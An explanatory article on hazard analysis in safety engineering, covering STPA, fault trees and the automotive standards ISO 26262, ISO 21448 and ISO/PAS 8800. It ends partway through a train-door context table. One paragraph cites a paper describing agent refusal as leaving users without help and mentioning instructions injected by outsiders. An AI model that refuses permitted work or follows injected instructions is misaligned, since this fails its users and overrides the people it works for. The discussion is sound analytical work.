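# Hazard analysis as a source of safety constraints for AI

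## What is a safety constraint, and how does it differ from a full specification?

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, analysts work out how a system could cause harm and what conditions would prevent it, preferably before anyone builds the system. The practice began with missiles and chemical plants and spread to aircraft and cars, and some engineers now apply it to AI. It produces a list of safety constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy to prevent a dangerous state or to limit the harm if one arises. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another. A full specification of air transport would be far longer because it would also have to cover where the aircraft go, how late they may run and how much it may all cost.

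### Losses, hazards and causes

The analysis starts by identifying the losses to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Examples include death, injury, a wrecked vehicle, a leak of sensitive information, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Managers, regulators or customers decide which losses an analysis will cover.

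A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to explain why analysts need to identify hazards as well as losses. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the same reason, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over.

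A hazard in this sense is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" is a hazard. It describes the aircraft in relation to one another, it leads to a collision if nobody turns away in time, and designers want to prevent it because aircraft can operate without it. "Aircraft in flight" can also lead to a loss in a bad enough environment, but it isn't a hazard because aircraft must fly to be useful, so designers don't want to prevent it.

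Leveson and Thomas do not count "brake failure" as a hazard, because it describes one component and is therefore a possible cause of a hazard. The hazard would be something like "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles". A vehicle can get into that state with working brakes if the driver is distracted, the road is wet or the software never sends the braking command. An analyst who writes down "brake failure" will require better brakes and may never look at the other causes. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard ("aircraft experiences an unsafe state"), because it makes the definition circular. As a rule of thumb, they suggest no more than seven to ten hazards at this level, since gaps are hard to spot in a long and detailed list.

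### Turning a hazard into a constraint

Once engineers have written down a hazard, they invert it to get the constraint. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes the constraint that aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects. "Airframe integrity is lost" becomes a requirement to maintain airframe integrity under worst-case conditions. Each constraint includes a reference to its hazard, and each hazard includes a reference to its losses, so an engineer who doubts that a constraint is worthwhile can trace it back to the deaths or damage it is meant to prevent.

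Leveson and Thomas allow a second form of constraint, which applies when prevention has already failed. For example, if aircraft violate minimum separation, someone or something must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. These constraints are useful because they require less foresight. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink.

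Neither form names a solution. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave radar, controllers and collision-avoidance devices out of the separation constraint, because choosing a device early can hide a better one. As a result, inverting a hazard achieves very little by itself. It only establishes what must hold, and nearly all the work of STPA is finding out how that constraint could be violated.

### What a constraint leaves open

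Air traffic control has to keep aircraft apart and get as many of them as possible through the airspace. The separation constraint covers only the first job. Suppose two landing schedules both keep every aircraft at the required distance, but one delays four hundred passengers by an hour. The constraint permits both. A complete objective, a specification that ranks or judges all of a system's behaviour, would have to rank these two schedules and every other possible pair.

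Computer scientists have an exact version of part of this distinction. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the runs that have the property. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage:

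$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta \in S^{\omega}: \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $S^{\omega}$ is the set of infinite sequences of states, $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. If two aircraft come too close at 14:03, they have broken the separation rule, whatever they do afterwards. A liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite beginning of a run can rule it out, because every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$. "The aircraft eventually lands" is a liveness property if we ignore the limit that fuel puts on flight time. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also observe that a safety property can never require something to happen at some point.

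A system that does nothing therefore satisfies every safety property, but it also never does anything good, as Hillel Wayne notes in the newsletter Computer Things. Aircraft locked in separate hangars, for example, keep their distance from one another. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that NASA would never launch a spacecraft if it put safety before everything else, so it has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of its mission. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. An agent that refuses a task leaves its user without help, and the paper treats refusal as the degenerate case of a limit on action, in which no action is permitted. Its criterion for a good action therefore requires the agent to accomplish what the user intended, stay within its authority, and be free of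 instructions injected by an outsider.

The engineers' constraints do not exactly match the computer scientists' safety properties. "If separation is lost, act to prevent a collision" requires a response, and Alpern and Schneider class a requirement that one event eventually follow another as a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because the violation then occurs at an identifiable point. A larger complication is that requirements for usefulness can enter the analysis through the list of losses. Stakeholders may include loss of mission in that list, and the *Handbook*'s own sample hazards include "satellite is unable to collect scientific data". Inverting that hazard gives a constraint that the satellite must be able to collect the data. Each such entry moves the constraints closer to the complete objective that the analyst hoped to avoid writing. There is disagreement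 over whether the constraints or a complete objective would be easier to get right.

### Accidents in which no part failed

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander suggests that a system needs constraints as a whole even when its parts are reliable. The probe's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software was already running when the legs unfolded because its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, but the software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

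A device that enforces one safety constraint can contribute to violating another. Many aircraft have an interlock that blocks reverse thrust until switches register weight on the wheels, because reverse thrust in the air is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. Without reverse thrust, the engines drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The interlock had contributed to violating the constraint that aircraft stay on the runway.

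Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), analyses a larger case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor burst even though the protective equipment had worked as designed.

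Whether "nothing failed" is true of Moerdijk depends on what counts as a failure. The operators did not respond to alarms and added heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson concedes that most accident reports would call this human failure, but replies that the operators had no training in starting up the plant, no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and reason to think that alarms were normal during a restart. One could likewise call the missing requirement on the Polar Lander a failure of the engineering process. But an analyst would not have found either accident by asking what would happen if each piece of hardware broke.

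Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to the habit of analysing a system's parts separately and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and affect each other only in simple, direct ways. Older electromechanical equipment met these conditions closely enough, but software does not, because it causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, rather than by wearing out or breaking at random.

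### From fault trees to STPA

Most of the methods that Leveson criticises date from the decades after the Second World War. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component of a system could fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, the US military introduced it in 1949 to evaluate reliability, and analysts can overlook important combinations of failures because they generally consider failures one at a time. Fault tree analysis starts with a single event that must not happen and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Ericson (1999) credits it to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, who developed it around 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* dates its start to 1962 and describes how the company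 then adapted it to aircraft.

The chemical industry developed its own method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team looks for deviations from design intent. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to quantities such as flow or pressure, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP* gives the example of refuelling a ship at sea. Considering "no flow", the team finds that a closed valve could cause it and that the pump would then run dry and might leak, so it recommends an automatic cut-out. The method began at the British company ICI, where three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates that work to 1964 and the first trial of the finished method to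 1968. ICI's tutors first taught it to outsiders in 1974, in a fully booked course held shortly after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people.

Doubts about the approach grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac and colleagues agree with his explanation but think his conclusion is too pessimistic. They say that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and that designers can also replace a dangerous material or loosen the links between parts.

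Leveson's alternative, the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. Operators, programs, managers and regulators must all keep a process within its safety constraints. Losses occur when their control is inadequate, often because they have an inaccurate model of the process or don't get the feedback they need. Component failure is one cause among several. STAMP is a theory of how accidents happen, and STPA is the analysis procedure Leveson built on it. ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has issued guidance on STPA. In 2026 Leveson described STPA as widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in chemical processing, where HAZOP is still common.

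### Systems without a fixed task

Every system in this history had a purpose that its designers knew, but general-purpose AI does not, or not in the same way. The term covers models and agents usable for many tasks that their developers did not specify in advance, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) contrasts them with models limited to one function. The same language model may draft a contract and repair a database. Its designers cannot list its tasks because users supply them after release, in ordinary language, and because other companies connect the model to tools and data that its developer has never seen. The designers also do not fully know what the model can do. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the international report as finding that it is often hard to predict how and why models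 acquire new capabilities, "even for developers".

Whether a state is a hazard to prevent depends on what the system is for. Analysts can rule out "aircraft in flight" because they know aircraft are meant to fly. But "the agent sends a document to someone outside the company" describes normal work for an agent used in sales, and may be a catastrophe for one used at a law firm. An analyst can write hazards for one specific deployment, or look for a state that is unacceptable in every deployment, such as private data reaching a person with no right to see it. The second approach covers more systems, but someone still has to establish who has the right to see what in each one.

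## How do fault trees and ISO 26262 turn hazards into requirements?

Engineers use fault trees and ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, to work out what each sensor, program and brake has to do to meet a constraint such as "the vehicle keeps a safe distance from obstacles". With a fault tree, they find the combinations of events that would break the constraint and write a requirement against each one. With ISO 26262, they rate how dangerous each malfunction would be, and the rating determines how strictly they must guard against it. Both methods work best on hazards caused by equipment failures. The industry has since added two standards for systems that can be dangerous while working as designed, one of them specifically for AI.

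### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the event to be prevented, called the top event. The analyst identifies what could directly cause it and connects those causes to it with an AND gate if they must all occur together, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst repeats this for each cause, stopping at basic events, which are typically failures of single components.

For a car with automatic emergency braking, a fault tree's top event could be "the car does not brake for an obstacle ahead". Let A be a failure of the camera, B a failure of the radar, and C a failure of the controller that commands the brakes. Either sensor can detect an obstacle alone, so the car fails to brake if (A and B) or C.

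A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. A, B and C together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because C alone is enough. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {A, B} and {C}.

Suppose that on any one trip A and B each have a probability of 0.001, C has a probability of 0.00001, and all three are independent. Probabilities multiply under an AND gate. Under an OR gate they add, minus the overlap:

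$$P(A \wedge B) = 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

$$P(\text{top}) = 0.000001 + 0.00001 - (0.000001 \times 0.00001) \approx 0.000011$$

The overlap is so small that analysts usually ignore it. The controller contributes about 91% of the total, although it is a hundred times more reliable than either sensor. Making the camera ten times more reliable would cut the total by only 8%, while adding a second, independent controller as reliable as the first would cut it by 91%.

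Each minimal cut set yields its own requirement. For {C}, no single controller failure may prevent braking or, if a second controller is too expensive, the failure probability of the only controller must stay below a stated limit. For {A, B}, the camera and the radar must not fail from the same cause, because multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If they share a power supply that fails on one trip in 10,000, they will fail together at least that often, which is a hundred times the figure in the tree. The engineers would require separate power supplies, and probably also a warning when one sensor fails, so that nobody drives for months with only one working.

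### An obstacle that the model misclassifies

Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the road in low sun. The camera and radar deliver good data and the controller is working, but the perception model, a neural network that turns sensor data into a list of objects, classifies the lorry as an overhead sign, and the car doesn't brake. Neither A, B nor C has occurred, so this outcome is impossible according to the tree. The tree includes "the model classifies an obstacle as harmless" only if someone thought to add it as a fourth event, D, under the OR gate. If D has a probability of 0.001, the total rises about ninetyfold, from 0.000011 to about 0.00101. The arithmetic in the smaller tree was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the missing branch.

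Adding D to the fault tree is easier than giving it a probability. Engineers can measure how fast components wear out on a test bench, but a misclassification depends on what is in front of the car. The model may misclassify the same lorry in the same light every time, and a second copy of the model would make the same mistake.

Engineers can still estimate such probabilities from driving data. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did so for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. The estimated probabilities of a miss are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$, since no misses in 1,000 encounters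 doesn't prove that a sensor never misses. The vote fails if any two sensors miss:

$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

In effect this is a fault tree with three minimal cut sets, one for each pair of sensors, and its basic events are errors in the output of sensors that are working normally. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors being independent. Werling and colleagues assume this in a first analysis because cameras, lidar and radar work on different principles, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian from all three.

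### From a vehicle function to a safety goal

Fault tree analysis starts from a top event. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), part of ISO 26262, sets out a procedure for finding one in three stages: item definition, hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the functional safety concept.

An item is a function at the level of the whole vehicle, such as automatic emergency braking. After defining what it does, engineers consider how it could malfunction, for example by braking when it shouldn't or braking too late. They then combine each hazard with an operational situation to get a hazardous event. Unintended full braking at walking pace in a car park is a different hazardous event from the same braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

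Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
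| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the function malfunctions. Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Events below A are labeled QM, for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Engineers look up the level in a table, but when every rating is at least 1, adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

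Unintended full braking on a busy motorway might rate S3 because a rear-end collision at that speed can kill, E4 because people often drive on busy motorways, and C3 because nobody has time to react. The total is 10, so the event is ASIL D. If the function operated only in a rare situation, such as towing on snow, exposure would fall to E2 and the event to ASIL B, even though a collision would be just as deadly and hard to avoid. Real ratings depend on details like these. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues put certain types of unwanted deceleration in ASIL D and some types of unintended braking in ASIL C.

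The engineers then write a safety goal, the top-level requirement for the hazardous event. Here it could be "the car shall not brake at full force unless the driver or a real obstacle requires it (ASIL D)". Like an inverted hazard in STPA, the goal names no device. Engineers then derive functional safety requirements from it and assign them to parts of the design. One might require the emergency-braking function to confirm an obstacle with both the camera and the radar before it commands full braking. Another might require the brake controller to reject any full-braking command from that function without this confirmation. Engineers can use fault trees again here, with "the car violates the safety goal" as the top event. The hardware part of ISO 26262 includes an evaluation of how random hardware failures could violate each goal.

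A requirement that serves one goal can work against another. In the earlier tree, the car failed to brake for an obstacle only if both sensors failed. If both must confirm the obstacle, a failure of either one prevents full braking, and the probability of missing an obstacle rises from 0.000011 to about 0.002. Werling and colleagues therefore use three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote, so that one mistaken sensor can neither trigger the brakes nor prevent them from working.

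### Why a hazard needs a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines a hazard more narrowly than STPA does. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the chain of definitions:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context, by society's valid moral concepts.
- Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.
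- Harm is physical injury or damage to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that is unintended with respect to the item's design intent.

In ISO 26262, a hazard must come from malfunctioning behaviour, which means behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. If the car does something dangerous that they intended, there is by definition no hazard. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. Engineers will analyse what happens when a car fails to slow down for bad road surfaces if the item definition requires it to slow down. Without that requirement, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will produce no safety requirement about it. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through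 stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. This led to a safety recall, although the software was doing what its designers intended. In STPA, by contrast, a car crossing a junction without stopping can be in a hazardous state whatever its designers intended.

ISO acknowledges this limit in the scope statement of ISO 26262, which excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems and says that other standards can complement it. Koopman and Widen also point out that the standard doesn't count property damage as harm, and that engineers must reduce the risk of each hazard but aren't explicitly required to add the risks up. A car with two hundred hazards could pass on each one and still be too dangerous as a whole. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, counts damage to property and the environment as losses and bases its assessment of the vehicle on overall risk.

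The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, but ISO opened a 12-week ballot on drafts of several parts of a third edition on 14 October 2026. The listed scope of the hardware draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, still covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

### Controllability when nobody is driving

Controllability depends on whether someone, in most cars the driver, can prevent the injury. Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping system to show how much the driver's ability to intervene helps. If the system steers too hard, the driver can't hold the car even with both hands on the wheel, so the function needs an ASIL D safety mechanism. Engineers can provide one by limiting the steering force, which doesn't require the car to interpret its surroundings. If the system drifts out of the lane within that limit, the driver can probably steer back,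 so the event is rated C1 and usually classified as QM. Road tests can then show that such drifts are rare enough, for example one in 1,000 hours.

This works up to Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, because the driver has to supervise. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so they may not notice a slow drift in time. With severity S3 and exposure E4, a change in controllability from C1 to C3 raises the event from ASIL B to ASIL D. The force limiter doesn't prevent a slow drift, so the strict requirement now applies to the software that finds the lane.

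Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within one metre. Engineers can make violations rarer, but intensive testing will always turn up more. Perception software therefore can't satisfy such a requirement by having every known error corrected, as ISO 26262 expects. The standard allows for residual probabilities of random hardware failure, but has no comparable allowance for a perception system that is usually right.

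Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles with no crew. If engineers rate every event C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. A human driver also keeps the vehicle within its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. Without a driver, the vehicle itself has to recognise fog, not start a trip in it, and respond safely if it comes down halfway through. Stopping is not always safe, since robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco have obstructed emergency crews. Koopman and Widen conclude that engineers need a new definition of safety.

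### ISO 21448 and dangers without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022 as ISO 21448 and often called SOTIF, covers systems that are dangerous without being faulty. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and software for situational awareness, such as emergency braking and automated driving. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and doesn't refer to design intent. This definition is slightly circular, but it brings the pothole into the analysis.

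ISO 21448 attributes hazardous behaviour to functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the requirements, such as the missing rule about potholes. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a perception model that can't recognise an overturned lorry against low sun. Either one may do no harm for years until a triggering condition occurs, such as the pothole or the combination of lorry and sun. Engineers using the standard must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

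They sort driving scenarios into four areas, by whether anyone has identified the scenario and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes. | Engineers have found that the car misses pedestrians in low sun. |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a herd of goats, but nobody has tried it. | The car would drive into an overturned lorry, and nobody has tried that either. |

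For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the system or narrow its operational design domain, for instance by disabling the function in low sun. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, expert analysis and test drives, then handle the ones they find in the same way. They aim to shrink both groups of scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

Engineers can't count unknown scenarios directly, so they have to infer the remaining risk from how rarely new problems appear. If test cars drive $n$ hours without a hazardous event, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. To show a rate below one in 10 million hours, they would need 30 million hours without an event, or a thousand cars driving day and night for more than three years. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap".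 Koopman and Widen make the related criticism that ISO 21448 allows for repeated rounds of testing and correction but still relies on engineers completing the specification well enough before release.

ISO 21448 can identify hazards that the ASIL procedure in ISO 26262 misses. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, they rated this event QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which called for a further assessment of residual risk. Assuming that this risk was too high, they derived a new requirement that the system use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its operational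 design domain. Their tree of possible causes included a flaw in what the model had learned, a type of cause missing from the emergency-braking tree.

The 2022 edition remains in force, and ISO began work on a draft of the second in July 2026.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and requirements for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components, mainly those that use machine learning. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), engineers still apply ISO 26262 to the vehicle function as a whole and to its conventional parts, and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and its trained models. They add ISO 21448 if the function relies on complex sensors.

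Engineers start with a safety requirement they have already derived for the vehicle and assigned to the AI system, then refine it in terms that suit a trained model. The document's chapter on this covers how to define the input space, limit output errors, and choose metrics and thresholds. For the requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, the input space might include children, wheelchair users, darkness and heavy rain. The limit on output errors might require that the model never lose a pedestrian for more than a fifth of a second. The metric might be the share of pedestrians missed, with a maximum for each lighting condition and a stated level of statistical confidence. Other chapters cover the training data, which would need enough examples of children in the dark.

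Skoglund and colleagues explain that when the model can't meet its requirements, perhaps because suitable data are scarce, engineers go back to the design of the whole system. They can restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor, or put a simpler conventional component around the model. In their case study, a neural network estimates how much charge remains in a car battery, and a monitor without AI watches the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Most of the responsibility for safety then falls on the monitor, which engineers can check by ordinary methods. But some safety requirements stay with the model unless the monitor can intervene in every way that the model might fail. The battery network keeps some requirements because its wrong estimates can look plausible. For example, it might repeat the same value while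 the real charge changes.

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 is usable only after someone has divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 has no good way to handle a perception system's occasional errors, and ISO 21448 calls for dividing the risk at Level 3 and above but, in their view, is vague about how to do it.

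A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this step matters. Suppose society accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, and a car meets a pedestrian in its lane once every 1,000 hours. The car can then miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If three equally good sensors vote as in BMW's example and their errors are independent, each can miss about one pedestrian in 170. If the same conditions defeat all three at once, each can miss only one in 10,000, a target nearly sixty times stricter. Engineers can't set a threshold for the camera's model until they know how often its errors coincide with those of the lidar and the radar, which they can't learn by studying the model alone.

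ISO considers it impossible to prescribe in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to argue its own case from the principles in the document. BMW's engineers did the breakdown by measuring the uncertainties in the sensors and in traffic, simulating large numbers of encounters, and checking which uncertainties contributed most to the risk. Regulators approved the resulting system, which is good evidence that the method is workable, though only for traffic jams on motorways.

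ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary document, for revision in February 2026. In October it registered two projects to replace the document with full international standards. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will cover definitions, and Part 2 will cover general requirements. Further parts are planned to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

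## How does STPA derive safety constraints?

In STPA, analysts start by listing the commands that people and machines can give. They work out when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous, and write a constraint for each such case. Then they look for reasons why the constraint might be broken, including reasons that involve no failure. Engineers using ISO 26262 start instead from the ways a vehicle function could malfunction.

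Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps:

| Step | What analysts start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | What stakeholders value, and the system's boundary | Losses, hazards and system-level constraints |
| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints, and whatever is known of the design | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The control structure and the hazards | Unsafe control actions, and a constraint on a controller for each |
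| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the control structure | Causal accounts, and further requirements on feedback, timing and design |

Analysts don't have to follow the steps in strict order. If they find a dangerous command that matches none of their hazards, they go back and add a hazard. They can also begin before a detailed design exists, since one controller, one command and one controlled process are enough for step 3.

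A train-door controller with the command "open doors" can illustrate all four steps. The example comes from John Thomas's 2013 MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Thomas later wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The losses are that a passenger falls out of the train, a closing door injures someone, or people cannot escape in an emergency. Thomas lists three hazards:

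- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: The doors open while the train is moving or is not at a platform.
- H-3: Passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

Inverting H-2 gives the constraint that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving or away from a platform. Inverting H-3 gives the constraint that people must be able to get out during an emergency, meaning anything that requires them to leave the train, such as a fire. These constraints conflict if the train has stopped in a tunnel with a fire on board. Thomas treats opening the doors as correct in that case, so H-2 needs an exception for evacuating a stopped train.

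### Step 2: the control structure

Next, analysts draw the control structure, which is made up of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, or control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It selects commands using a control algorithm, which for a person might be a written procedure, and a process model, which is the controller's information about the state of the process and its surroundings. The process model is what a driver believes, for example, or it may be a few values stored by a program, such as "train stopped: yes".

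In the train example, the controlled process is the doors. The door controller can issue four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them, and stop closing them. Sensors report the position of the doors and any obstruction. The controller also receives three inputs from elsewhere on the train: whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, and whether there is an emergency.

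Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up, so controllers higher on the page have more authority. An arrow from the controller to the doors means only that the design includes a way to send the command. Analysts don't assume that the controller will send it at the right time or that the doors will respond.

Analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. If a train's door controller is responsible for letting people out during a fire, its process model must include whether there is a fire and whether the train has stopped, so the design needs a fire detector and a speed signal. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

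A false process model can produce a dangerous command even when every component works. Suppose the door controller calculates the train's speed from wheel rotation, and the train brakes hard on wet leaves as it reaches the platform. The wheels lock and slide, and the sensor correctly reports that they are not turning. The controller records the train as stopped and opens the doors as programmed while the train is still doing 20 km/h. A fault tree built only from failures of the sensor, the controller and the door motor would not include this event.

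Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem on an aircraft. Wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the automatic brake controller registers the aircraft as stationary and doesn't brake.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and analysts invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller:

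| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives the command | The door controller gives "open doors" while the train is moving [H-2] | It must not give "open doors" while the train is moving |
| The controller withholds the command | The door controller does not give "open doors" when the train has stopped in an emergency [H-3] | It must give "open doors" when the train has stopped in an emergency |
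| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The door controller gives "open doors" more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency [H-3] | It must give "open doors" within X seconds of the stop |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The door controller stops opening the doors before people can get through in an emergency [H-3] | It must keep opening the doors until people can get through |

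A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. In the table's first entry, these are "the door controller", "gives", "open doors", "while the train is moving" and "H-2".

The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was dangerous in every context. "The controller opens the doors, resulting in a fall" is badly formed because it leaves out the condition that engineers need to write a constraint. The context must also describe the actual state of the world. "The controller opens the doors when it wrongly registers the train as stopped" is badly formed because it includes one possible cause of the error, which could distract the analyst from others.

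Analysts keep an unsafe control action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. For example, a mechanical lock might hold the doors shut above walking pace, but in the worst case the lock doesn't work, so the controller still must not command the doors to open.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But early uses of STPA did not include commands that last too long. According to Thomas, that category was added in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed cases that nobody had found before.

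### The eight contexts

That procedure is the context table. Analysts choose the variables that matter to the hazards, list every combination of their values, and judge whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous in each one. Three yes-or-no variables have $2^3 = 8$ combinations:

| Context | Moving | At a platform | Emergency | Giving "open doors" | Withholding "open doors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
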